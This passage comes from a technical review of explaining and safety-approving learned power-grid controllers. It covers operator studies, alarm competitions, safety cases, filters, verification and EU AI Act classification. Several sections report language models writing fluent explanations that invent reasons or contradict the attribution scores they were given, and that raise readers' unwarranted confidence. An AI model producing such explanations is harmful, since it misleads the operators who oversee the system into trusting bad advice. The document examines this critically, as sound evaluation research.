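The toy battery shows what can go wrong with those sentences. Suppose the prompt states that the battery is discharging at 10 kW and gives the Shapley scores for charge, the current price and the later price. It also mentions that evening demand strains the local feeder. The language model might write:

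*The battery is discharging because it is charged and electricity is expensive now but will soon be cheaper. This also relieves the feeder during the evening peak.*

The explanation's first sentence is correct. The second may be correct engineering, and a manager would probably welcome it, but the policy receives no data about the feeder, so it would discharge even if doing so overloaded the line. A manager who believed the second sentence might stop checking the feeder.

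The language model received scores showing which inputs mattered, but not the policy's formula, so it had to fill in the reasons from general knowledge of power systems. When the policy is a neural network, there is no short formula to check the explanation against. Adding grid facts to the prompt makes the physics more accurate, which makes the invented reasons more convincing.

Engineers could measure this problem fairly easily by giving the language model the scores from a different decision, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and comparing the marks its explanations receive. If the explanations scored just as well with the wrong scores, the marks would reflect the language model's knowledge of grids rather than how well it explained the controller.

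Studies outside the grid have found language models contradicting the attribution scores they were given. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a single worked case, a language model's text about a risky borrower. The text attributes the high risk partly to the borrower's age, income and plan to fund a new venture, but the scores had all three lowering the risk. Only one of the four claims that could be compared with the scores had the right direction, although the text reads smoothly and each claim sounds reasonable.

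Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain decisions about credit, employment and education from the top three SHAP inputs, the same number as in the voltage study. They also found plausible but false statements, triggered by particular input values. Since some of these values are more common in certain social groups, those groups received less faithful explanations. Using a more faithful language model to write the explanations removed that difference. On a grid, the equivalent would be explanations that are reliable for ordinary readings but wrong for unusual ones, so tests should report results for the two separately.

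Software can catch some of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for correction. It would flag the reversed claims about the borrower, but it couldn't check the sentence about the feeder because the feeder isn't in the table.

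The plain template scored a point lower than the language model, but it has the advantage that it can't generate new reasons, so its errors come from the attribution or the template's fixed wording. A control-room display could use fixed sentences for claims about the controller, simulation results for the effect of the action, and the language model only for general questions about the grid.

### Good prose and good decisions

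A text that matches its scores may still not help the reader. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They generated explanations of a kind rated high in quality in earlier work, then measured whether these improved readers' performance on five tasks. The readers were language models standing in for people, so the results are only limited evidence about operators.

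In one task, the readers judged how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data, the SHAP scores and the forecaster's general accuracy, and 39.2% when they also had the text. The difference was not statistically significant. The task was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit, because 29 of the 60 forecasts were in the same error category, so always choosing that category would have been right 48.3% of the time.

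The texts did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. Lukassen and colleagues report that having a text raised the readers' confidence regardless of its content. They also found that readers with a text were less likely to flag forecasts made from abnormal data, because the text made those data seem reasonable. If people react the same way, a fluent explanation could do the most harm during a sensor fault or an unfamiliar outage.

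### Assistants for the control room

Some other grid projects use language models to help choose or correct control actions, rather than only to explain a learned policy. The language model is then part of the decision process and needs explaining too.

In *eGridGPT* (2024), Choi, Jain and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory propose an assistant for control-room operators. It would read operating procedures, suggest actions and simulate them on a digital twin, a computer model updated to match the real grid. A human operator would make the final decision, partly because the assistant is not legally accountable.

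Using language models to read procedures may be more promising. The North American reliability standards alone run to 1,926 pages, and an operator can check a quoted rule against the original document. The operator can similarly check a suggested action with the digital twin, because the twin's results come from a power-flow model, not from the language model's text.

Choi and colleagues' case study is much more modest than their proposal. They used a small language model to match equipment names between the grid models used for operations and planning, where the same device often has different names. They then simulated a real grid event with the converted model and found that it closely matched the operational one. This supports using the tool to prepare data, but no operator received advice from it in the test.

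## What studies with grid operators have measured

None of the studies of explained grid controllers described so far measured whether explanations improved operators' decisions. Researchers have tested other kinds of decision support on people with control-room experience, but they mostly measured trust, workload and ease of use. A higher trust score is an improvement only if the advice is trustworthy.

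### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Suppose a learned controller proposes 100 switching actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares an operator who sees only the proposals with one who also sees an explanation, for two hypothetical kinds of explanation.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 72 | 72 |
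| Right advice rejected | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| **Correct decisions** | **72** | **74** | **88** |

The persuasive explanation increases the number of proposals the operator accepts from 68 to 90, and the number of wrong proposals among them from 8 to 18. The number of correct decisions still rises slightly, and a trust questionnaire would probably show an improvement. If accepting a wrong proposal does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, total harm rises from 100 units to 188 with the persuasive explanation and falls to 48 with the useful one.

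With the persuasive explanation, the operator accepts 90% of the right proposals and 90% of the wrong ones, and so no longer distinguishes between them. This matters most when the controller is often wrong. If only half its proposals were right during an unfamiliar outage, and the operator accepted right and wrong proposals at the same rates as before, 50% of decisions would be correct with the persuasive explanation and 67.5% with no explanation.

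In the original example, an operator who accepted every recommendation would be correct 80 times out of 100, more often than with no explanation, but would cause 200 units of harm. A study therefore needs to weigh errors by the harm they cause as well as count them. It should also compare the operator and controller working together with each working alone.

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) use "overtrust" or "misuse" for inappropriate reliance on automation, and "distrust" or "disuse" for rejection of its capabilities. Calibrated trust avoids both. To measure it, researchers need both good and bad advice and a way to tell them apart. Telling them apart is difficult on a grid because, as Wenskovitch and colleagues point out, several different actions may solve the same problem.

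### GridOptions, a tool that offers alternatives

The most direct evidence from working grid operators comes from TenneT, the Dutch transmission company. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates GridOptions, which it describes as one of the first AI-based decision tools in a transmission control room. GridOptions recommends ways to prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead.

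GridOptions uses multi-objective optimisation, not reinforcement learning. It searches for strategies that perform well on several measures at once and keeps a diverse set of them. Suppose one strategy leaves the busiest line at 92% of its limit after one switching action, while another leaves it at 84% after four. Neither is better on both measures, so the operator has to decide whether the extra margin is worth three more actions.

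The tool presents evidence for and against each option. According to Viebahn and colleagues, this uses the operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool, because operators aren't limited to accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

Recordings of three operators show which evidence they used. They started with the default strategy, found the hours with congestion, and checked which equipment was overloaded and by how much. They then added the tool's alternatives to the table, chose the best one, checked the loadings again, and opened a drawing of the substation to see which switches to operate. All of this information is about the grid, not about how the optimiser found its answers. This is consistent with the objections that operators gave Westerbeck when asked about proposed topologies. An interface of this kind could also display proposals from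 a learned controller.

The study included all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators. Each filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance, then worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Three later carried out broader tasks and rated the tool's usability and their own workload. The researchers chose two of these three for doing very well in the first session and the third for doing less well.

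| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Task success shows that the operators could use the interface. Four completed every task without help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. But the tasks tested whether operators followed the correct steps in the tool, so an operator could score 100 and still choose a poor strategy on a difficult day.

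The trust score is also hard to interpret as a judgement of GridOptions. The questionnaire covered confidence in AI decision tools in general, familiarity with them, and willingness to use them daily. Wenskovitch and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, distinguish a person's general tendency to trust automation from the trust they learn by using a particular system. The TenneT score combines the two. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them. They also differed in how much transparency they wanted, so one standard explanation might not suit all eight, even though they work in the same control room.

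Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that no test included poor advice, so the study can't show whether the operators would have noticed a bad strategy. Giving each operator one bad strategy wouldn't have been enough to find out. If operators accept bad advice 10% of the time and their decisions are independent, there is a 43% chance that all eight would reject it. With five bad strategies each, the chance that they would reject all 40 falls to about 1.5%.

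The study also did not compare GridOptions with a version that gives a single recommendation, so the claim that offering several options reduces over-reliance is still untested. The claim is plausible because operators have to compare the options before choosing. But if all the options depend on the same forecast and it underestimates the wind, they may all look safer than they are.

### One engineer and a contingency assistant

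Two papers from 2022 describe what appears to be a single experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The experiment tested ACAT, a prototype that recommends how to prevent the violations that would follow the loss of a line or transformer. ACAT combines a neural network with an algorithm that searches for corrective actions, and doesn't use reinforcement learning.

The experiment in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control-room operation. Over parts of three days in a replica control room, he trained on a simulated 118-bus grid and then dealt with seven scenarios, with and without ACAT. He always had an operations manual and could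 ignore ACAT's advice.

After each trial, he rated his trust on a scale from 1 to 5. In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the operating procedures on every component of the questionnaire. His average ratings in those scenarios ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures.

He had good reasons for this. ACAT often recommended disconnecting customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he got through every scenario without doing so. ACAT didn't suggest common measures such as switching lines or starting idle power plants. It also identified equipment by bus number, whereas operators know substations by name. He reported that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. A clearer explanation that helped him see that disconnecting customers was unnecessary would have been a success even if it lowered his trust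 further.

His distrust may not always have been justified. In one scenario, he had ACAT on the first attempt and only the procedures the next day. He was scored on how much he changed the grid, with lower scores being better, and he got 491 with ACAT and 568 without it. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that the tool helped him even though he didn't trust it. They conclude the same from a second scenario, but he had already solved that one without ACAT, so practice could explain the improvement. He also often disregarded ACAT, so his results with it available are only weak evidence of how well its advice would have worked.

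Another scenario shows why researchers should not rely on self-ratings. With ACAT available, the participant found a solution on the study console that removed every violation. He then carried out a shorter version on the main console, confident that fewer actions would be enough. The penalty score, which totals how far equipment is outside its limits, rose from 0 to 79. Yet he gave his own performance the highest possible rating in every scenario.

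The workload results have a similar problem. His answers on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, differed little with and without ACAT. But his heart-rate variability, which tends to fall as mental load rises, indicated a higher load with ACAT on every measure in three of the six scenarios analysed, and a lower load in one. TenneT's workload score of 0 comes from the same questionnaire, with no physical measurement.

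The only participant was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. One person's times and trust ratings cannot show how operators in general would respond. Both papers conclude that making a tool more transparent may not be enough to build trust if its recommendations don't improve as well.

### Alarms for a simulated operator

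An operator could also calibrate their trust if the controller warned them when it was likely to fail. The 2021 "with trust" edition of the Learning to Run a Power Network competition tested whether controllers could do this. Entrants had to build controllers that ran a simulated grid and raised an alarm when they had little confidence in their actions (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*). Each alarm had to identify which of three zones the trouble would occur in.

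The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget of up to three alarms. Each alarm reduced the budget by one, and the budget refilled by 1.5 alarms per day. A controller that raised alarms too freely would have none left when one was needed.

An alarm counted if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. The organisers reasoned that a later alarm would give an operator too little time to study the problem, while an earlier one would be too vague. If a controller raised a valid alarm L minutes before a blackout, the paper gives its score as

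100 · (1 − |35 − L| / 25) · F,

where F is 1 if the alarm named the correct zone and 0.67 if it didn't. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a week without a blackout scored 100. Alarms made up 30% of a controller's total score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the other 70%.

The best two controllers each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. The nine published alarm scores don't fit the formula above, but they all fit a version that squares the timing fraction, |35 − L| / 25. Under that version, only one of the nine alarms named the correct zone, whereas random guessing would get about three right. Marot and colleagues also judge that the alarms were not selective enough about time or place.

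The winner raised an average of 0.63 alarms per day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and had eight blackouts. Many of these alarms may have marked real dangers that the controller then dealt with. Even so, an operator who left other work for each alarm would usually see no blackout follow, and might start to ignore them.

The winning controller searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if it found none that relieved an existing overload. An operator could therefore treat an alarm as a faithful explanation of why the controller needed help, although the alarm might still indicate the wrong zone.

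Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two other controllers, a passive one that did nothing and an active one that used simulation to choose its actions. Neither completed any of the 24 monthly scenarios. A rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios for the passive controller and 10 for the active one. Adding a check for the effects of further line losses raised these figures to 21 and 13. A passive controller's failures are easier to predict because an overload will probably persist. An alarm for an active controller also has to predict whether the controller's next actions will work.

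The competition didn't measure operators' trust, because no operator took part. The attention budget was a number in the simulator, and nobody responded to the alarms, so the results can't show whether 35 minutes would be enough for an operator to understand the problem and prevent the blackout, or how many false alarms an operator would tolerate. The word "trust" refers to a model in which a controller earns trust through credibility, reliability and familiarity. That model influenced the rules, but the competition didn't test it on people.

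### AI4REALNET's test protocol

AI4REALNET, a European project, plans to test such systems with people. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, covers the year to September 2025. It describes an evaluation framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for power grids, railways and air traffic. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test whether the AI copes and recovers. Other parts of the protocol assess workload, trust and user experience, using an interface that displays the AI's recommendations. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns.

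The researchers could use the simulated failures to test how operators respond to poor advice, which the TenneT study didn't include. For instance, they could corrupt a measurement, let the controller make a bad recommendation, and see whether operators notice. The progress report doesn't say whether the human tests will do this.

AI4REALNET has also developed software that estimates a person's stress and cognitive performance from an electrocardiogram. These estimates are meant to help the AI adapt to its operator, which the developers expect to increase trust and acceptance. Tests would need to check whether that trust is calibrated to the AI's reliability, because adaptations that make a stressed operator more likely to accept advice might also make them more likely to accept bad advice.

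The project does not appear to have published any results from studies with operators by early October 2026. In the presentation *AINETUS*, Bessa, the project's coordinator, gives April 2026 as the planned date for bringing the software's components together at RTE and March 2027 as the project's end. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the consortium has since released its grid assistant as open-source software. Other companies can now run their own tests, but the release isn't evidence that the assistant improves operators' decisions.

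### Better measures from outside energy

Some experiments outside the energy sector have measured more than a trust score. Amir and Amir tested whether people chose the better of two game-playing agents, and the SySLLM study tested whether participants could identify an agent from its summary. Lakkaraju and Bastani measured over-reliance more directly by showing experts a misleading explanation of a bail model.

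None of these three experiments asked people to accept or reject a series of actions, some right and some wrong. A grid study could combine that task with two others, since an explanation might help with one task and not the rest. Operators could predict the controller's action before seeing it, which would test whether the explanations had taught them how the controller behaves. The researchers could also feed the controller a faulty voltage reading and ask operators to find the cause of its strange advice.

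An operator may also stop using a controller that is frustrating to work with, even when its advice is good. Marot and colleagues cite a 2021 MIT study that found state-of-the-art agents could be frustrating teammates in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

### Trained operators under time pressure

The warnings about measurement are the findings most likely to apply in a control room. Confidence and preference did not track accuracy in the game experiments, and the ACAT participant overrated his own performance despite his training. The bail experiment also showed that expertise doesn't remove the risk of being misled by an explanation.

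The size of any benefit is much less likely to carry over. Someone who has just watched a game-playing agent knows little about it beyond what was in the clips or text. Operators know their grid, have written procedures and can simulate an action before taking it. They may therefore catch errors that a novice would miss, as the ACAT participant did with the recommendations to disconnect customers. They may also learn nothing new from an explanation that would teach a novice a lot.

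Operators also have deadlines. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:30 and a switch takes eight minutes to arrange, the operator must decide by 14:22. An alert at 14:10 leaves 12 minutes to read the advice, check it and perhaps speak to a colleague.

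The ACAT experiment suggests that advice can quickly use up that time. Its operations manual allowed 15 minutes to correct the most serious low-voltage problems. In one scenario, the participant needed just under 8 minutes without ACAT and just over 15 minutes with it, even though he had seen the problem before. He also made more checks with ACAT. Such checks are part of calibrated trust, but an operator without time for them must accept the advice unchecked or ignore it.

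GridOptions avoids some of this pressure because operators use it to plan ahead, and in the recorded sessions they analysed the next day's congestion. Viebahn and colleagues note that a more stressful situation might have produced different results. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) is a thesis based partly on observations at TenneT. Koster reports that when forecasts don't match real conditions, operators have to search many systems for the information they need to find a remedy. Showing an explanation on another screen could add to that work.

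The tests with people also involved one person at a time. In practice, a decision may involve several operators, field teams and neighbouring grid companies. A colleague might notice an error the first operator missed, or each might assume the other had checked the advice.

Trust also changes with experience. At the start of the ACAT trials, the participant rated the tool about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, but those ratings fell quickly in the next scenario. Operators may therefore neglect a new tool at first, as happened with the Swissgrid prototype, and rely on it too much later, after months of good advice. Marot and colleagues describe the danger of "too much reliability", where operators stop following the system closely and don't know what is wrong when they suddenly have to take over.

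A single session would miss that change. Some research addresses repeated use, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes in its review a control-room study by Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2025) of AI decision support that involves reinforcement learning. For a grid controller, researchers could follow the same operators for several months and occasionally insert a bad recommendation into simulator training without warning. If the operators accepted more of these over time, their oversight would be weakening, even if their trust scores and the controller's ordinary results kept improving.

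## What safety approval needs beyond an explanation

Operators can judge only the actions a controller presents to them. Someone else has to decide beforehand whether the controller may run at all, including in conditions it hasn't yet encountered. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, companies support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

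### A safety case for a topology controller

Suppose a transmission company wants to let a learned controller switch substations on one regional grid. Its safety case might make this claim, with an invented target:

*Within its operating range, the controller and its safeguards will cause a loss of supply on fewer than one day in 10,000.*

That would allow about one such day in 27 years. The operating range is the set of conditions in which the claim applies. It might require that no more than one line is out for maintenance, demand is no higher than last winter's peak, and measurements are less than a minute old. The controller may take one action from an approved list every five minutes. The company claims nothing outside this range, so the controller has to hand over control there.

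The engineers then list what could go wrong and the evidence that deals with it.

| Hazard | Main evidence | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| An action overloads another line | Power flow solved before the action | Why the controller proposed it |
| The grid can't survive the next failure | N-1 check before the action | Very little |
| A reading is wrong | Comparison with other readings, tests with false readings | Which readings the policy relies on |
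| A series of acceptable actions ends badly | Closed-loop tests | Patterns for testers to investigate |
| The grid leaves the operating range | Monitoring, tests of the fallback | A condition missing from the range |
| A safeguard stops working | Tests that switch each safeguard off | Nothing |
| An operator accepts bad advice | Trials with right and wrong advice | Could reduce the risk or increase it |

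The claim follows only if the evidence addresses every hazard in the table and the table includes every important one, but no test can show that such a list is complete.

### Where an explanation helps

Explanations are most useful for finding mistakes in the safety argument. Attribution scores might show that the policy relies on a sensor the company plans to remove. A readable rule can expose a shortcut and the hazard it creates. For example, one rule in Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller opened lines to prevent the benchmark's attacks.

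Sensible explanations of a controller's decisions in a hundred states are not enough to approve it, because the safety claim covers every state in the operating range. An explanation can still be enough to refuse approval if it shows that the controller made even one decision for a bad reason.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for factory air compressors that used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. The team used SHAP, gradients and hand-made test states, including extreme ones, to examine when it switched compressors on. Its decisions depended mostly on system pressure and forecast demand, which makes physical sense. The team also reports that it stayed within the system's limits.

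The reward that Bezold and colleagues print penalizes only energy use, excess pressure and frequent switching. It has no penalty for pressure that is too low, which could stop the machines that run on the compressed air. A chart showing that the policy responds to pressure doesn't show whether anything protects the lower limit, so an approver would have to test that separately. Bezold and colleagues also want more research on rare and adversarial conditions before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical systems.

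### Checking an action before it happens

The most direct safeguard is to calculate what an action would do before carrying it out:

1. Take the latest measurements and remove or correct any that contradict the others.
2. Apply the proposed action to a model of the grid and solve the power flow.
3. Reject the action if a line is overloaded, a voltage is outside its limits or the power flow has no solution.
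4. Remove one line, transformer or generator from the model, solve again and apply the same limits. Repeat this for every remaining element.

The fourth step is the N-1 check. In the earlier triangle of identical lines between substations A, B and C, the generator is at A and demand at B is 90 MW. Each line can carry 100 MW. The direct line carries 60 MW and the route through C carries 30 MW. If the controller opens the line from A to C, the direct line carries all 90 MW. This is within its limit, so the action passes the third step, but it fails the N-1 check because losing the direct line would then cut B off from the generator.

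Checking one action on a national model with 5,000 elements would take 50 seconds on a single processor if each power flow takes a hundredth of a second. That is fast enough to check a few proposals in a five-minute cycle but far too slow for load shedding.

Controllers that simulated actions before taking them still failed sometimes in tests by Liu and Tian and by de Jong and colleagues. Neither controller had to pass a full N-1 check, but even that check assumes that the grid model and measurements are right, that the switch operates as modelled, and that only one element fails at a time. An ordinary power flow also describes the grid after it has settled, so it can miss an instability in the first few seconds.

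### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A check can only accept or reject. A safety filter goes further and substitutes an action that is allowed. If a is the proposed action and S(s) is the set of actions considered safe in state s, the filter solves

minimize |a′ − a| subject to a′ ∈ S(s),

and carries out a′. When a is already safe, the filter leaves it alone.

The toy battery's formula ignores the voltage on the local feeder, but a filter can take it into account. Suppose the voltage is 1.04 times its normal level, the limit is 1.05, and each kilowatt the battery discharges raises the voltage by 0.002. The battery can safely discharge at up to 5 kW, so the filter cuts the policy's 10 kW to 5 kW. This guarantee holds only if the true rise is no more than 0.002 per kilowatt. If it is 0.003, the filtered action takes the voltage to 1.055, over the limit.

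Switching actions have no natural "nearest" alternative, so a topology filter can work down the controller's ranked list until it finds an action that passes the N-1 check. If none passes, it has to leave the grid as it is or call the operator.

A filter that checks only one step ahead can also allow an action that leaves no safe action later. Suppose the feeder stays within its limit at noon only if the battery can absorb 5 kW of solar power for two hours. A controller that fills the battery at 10 a.m. breaks no rule at that time, but by noon no safe action remains. To prevent this, the filter has to keep 10 kWh of the battery free through the morning. In general, S(s) should include only actions after which the filter can still find a safe one.

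Filters also change what needs explaining, as the fixed rule in the Indian microgrid did. If a filter intervenes often, operators can learn more about what happened from its log than from the policy's attribution scores.

### Training for safety without a filter

Another approach is to train the controller to respect a limit. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, did this on a simulated grid with 39 buses and 10 generators. The controller receives seven readings and can disconnect up to 20% of the initial demand at each of three buses per step. After a short circuit, voltages have to recover to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds.

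Vu and colleagues write the requirement as a function f that is negative when a voltage breaks the limits. Training then maximizes the expected value of

r + λ·f,

where r is the ordinary reward and λ sets how much safety counts. After each round, λ doubles if any simulated run broke a limit and halves if none did.

The tests covered two faults. After a fault at bus 4, which was also in the training set, three buses recovered too slowly under a controller trained without f, while all four monitored buses met the requirement under one trained with f. The controller trained with f also did better after a fault at bus 7, which was not in its training set.

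These results show an improvement but are weak evidence for approval. Three of the nine training scenarios had a fault lasting zero seconds, so they were all the same fault-free case. The mathematical version of the constraint also applies only to the average of f, which can stay positive despite a violation, as when f is 0.05 in nine runs and −0.4 in the tenth. The rule for λ responds to that tenth run during training, but nothing blocks a bad action once the controller is in use.

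The definition of safety also has a gap, because f allows voltages up to 1.5 times normal, far above what transmission equipment normally tolerates for long. Shedding too much load can raise voltage, so a controller could satisfy f while creating an overvoltage hazard. An engineer can see this immediately from the formula for f, but an attribution method might correctly show that the policy responds to low voltage without revealing the problem.

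### Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification proves that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a stated range. The toy battery's policy can be written as a small neural network with two hidden units:

discharge in kW = 10·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) − 6·max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2).

It matches the original formula in all eight states but also accepts values between 0 and 1. Suppose an approver wants proof that the controller never discharges when the charge reading is 0. With x1 = 0, the first unit computes max(0, x2 − 1), which is 0 because x2 can't exceed 1. The second unit is 0 for a similar reason. So the discharge is 0 for every possible pair of prices, including untested pairs.

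The approver might also want proof that the output is never negative, since a negative output would charge the battery. A quick method tracks the range of each unit. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −6 and 10 kW. This range is correct, but it includes negative values, so it doesn't settle the question. The method treats the units as independent, although the second can never be larger than the first.

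The software gets an exact answer by splitting the problem into cases according to whether each unit is zero or positive. With two units there are four cases, and the lowest output in any case that can occur is 0, which completes the proof. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or more than 10³⁰. Verification tools rule out most of them without checking each one, but large networks remain difficult. A decision tree is already divided into cases, so An and colleagues could check every leaf of their heating and cooling tree and correct the faulty ones.

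A proof about the network doesn't automatically apply to the grid. If the charge sensor sticks at 1 (full), the controller may try to discharge an empty battery without violating the proven property, because that property covers only the sensor reading. To prove something about voltages over time, engineers must combine the network with a model of the grid and calculate the range of states it could reach at each step. Small overestimates compound. If each five-minute step widens the range by an extra 10%, after an hour it will be about three times as wide as it should be, and the proof may fail even though the controller is safe.

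The studies of learned topology controllers described so far report no such proof.

### Stress tests in closed loop

Tests can include things a proof leaves out, such as delays, forecasting errors and the effects of a long series of actions. They need to run in closed loop with the filter and the fallback, because the safety case covers the whole system.

Basic tests cover each line outage at different levels of demand. Testers can then make conditions harder by delaying measurements, freezing a reading or giving the controller an outdated map of the grid. Wan, Zeng and Sun found in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control* (2022) that corrupted measurements can mislead learned emergency controllers.

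Software can also search for failures. It starts from a run in which the controller did not fail, slightly changes the demand or the timing of an outage, and keeps any change that brings a line closer to its limit. After many rounds, it may find a failure that random testing would almost never reach. Engineers can use these failures to check whether a fix worked, but they need new scenarios to estimate how often the repaired controller fails.

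### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of episodes and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean episodes | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
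|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A hundred episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 3%. Supporting the safety case's target takes about 30,000 failure-free episodes, or about 47,000 if one fails. If each episode is a day, 30,000 episodes would take 82 years on the real grid. A simulator that takes a tenth of a second per five-minute step could run them in ten days on one processor.

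Current competition results fall far short of this. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' top-five entry failed in 9% of its final scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 13%.

Independence is often the weakest assumption. Suppose the 30,000 days come from only 300 records of weather and demand, each replayed 100 times with small random changes. If the record largely determines whether the controller fails, the evidence is closer to that from 300 independent days than 30,000, and the failure rate could be 1%. The test days also have to resemble the days the controller will run on. Extra runs can't correct a wrong line limit in the simulator, and the count of test days has to restart if the controller is retrained.

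Separate safeguards can reduce the testing needed. Suppose 300 clean days show that the controller proposes a dangerous action on fewer than 1% of days, and the filter blocks all of 300 dangerous test actions, so it probably misses fewer than 1%. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through on fewer than 1 day in 10,000. Confidence in this combined figure is at least 90%, somewhat lower than for either estimate alone, because both have to be right. But if the controller and the filter use the same wrong line limit, the filter may miss exactly the dangerous actions that the controller proposes, and the rate could be close to 1 day in 100.

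### Monitoring and fallback

A test result applies only to the operating range it covered, so software has to detect when the grid leaves that range. Some signs are simple, such as demand above the tested maximum or a second line out of service. Others appear only after the controller acts. If the model predicted that the busiest line would be at 86% of its limit and the meter shows 97%, either the model or a measurement is wrong, and the controller should stop until someone finds out which.

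*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, divides a decision system into eight functions. One checks the AI's behaviour for anomalies, and another checks whether its advice complies with the rules. Both are separate from the function that interacts with the operator, which is where the framework places explanations, so a clear explanation doesn't count as a compliance check. The paper proposes a design and doesn't measure how well the monitoring would work.

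A safety case can't rely on a controller to detect its own failures, since even the winner of the 2021 competition gave no valid alarm before some of its blackouts.

The fallback also has to be safe, and leaving the grid alone often isn't. The do-nothing controller on the 14-substation grid lasted only about three days on average, and in an emergency a grid may fail much sooner. Load shedding already has a better fallback in relays that disconnect demand when voltage drops below a fixed threshold. Vu and colleagues point out that these relays act quickly but shed more than necessary because they don't coordinate between substations. The extra shedding may be acceptable in a backup, provided that the relays use their own voltage sensors and the learned controller can't switch them off.

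### When the EU treats a controller as high-risk

The EU's AI Act also affects what approval requires, because it places additional duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record keeping, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. An electricity controller is high-risk if the organisation that develops or supplies it intends it to be a "safety component" in the management and operation of electricity supply.

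The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation and similar functions do not qualify, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

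An emergency load-shedding controller probably meets this definition because its purpose is to prevent a collapse, while a home battery controller that only reduces the electricity bill probably doesn't. A topology controller is harder to classify, because its provider may say that it exists to lower congestion costs, but a wrong switch could black out a city. If an independent filter blocks dangerous switches, the provider might also argue that a fault in the controller's neural network alone wouldn't endanger anyone.

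The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page don't settle the question, since none of them is a controller that switches the grid. The page lists a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it detects anomalies so that a human operator can check them. A provider could easily struggle to tell these two descriptions apart.

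In the more helpful road examples, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that analyses traffic without directly triggering changes is not. By analogy, a grid controller that operates switches itself is more likely to be high-risk than one that only advises. However, the law firm Cuatrecasas reports the Commission's view that human involvement doesn't rule out a high-risk classification, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

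Eurelectric (2025), which represents Europe's electricity companies, asked for the category to cover only AI that directly affects safety components. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the draft guidelines as a narrow gateway because a system has to meet several conditions at once. The European Commission (2026) notes in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

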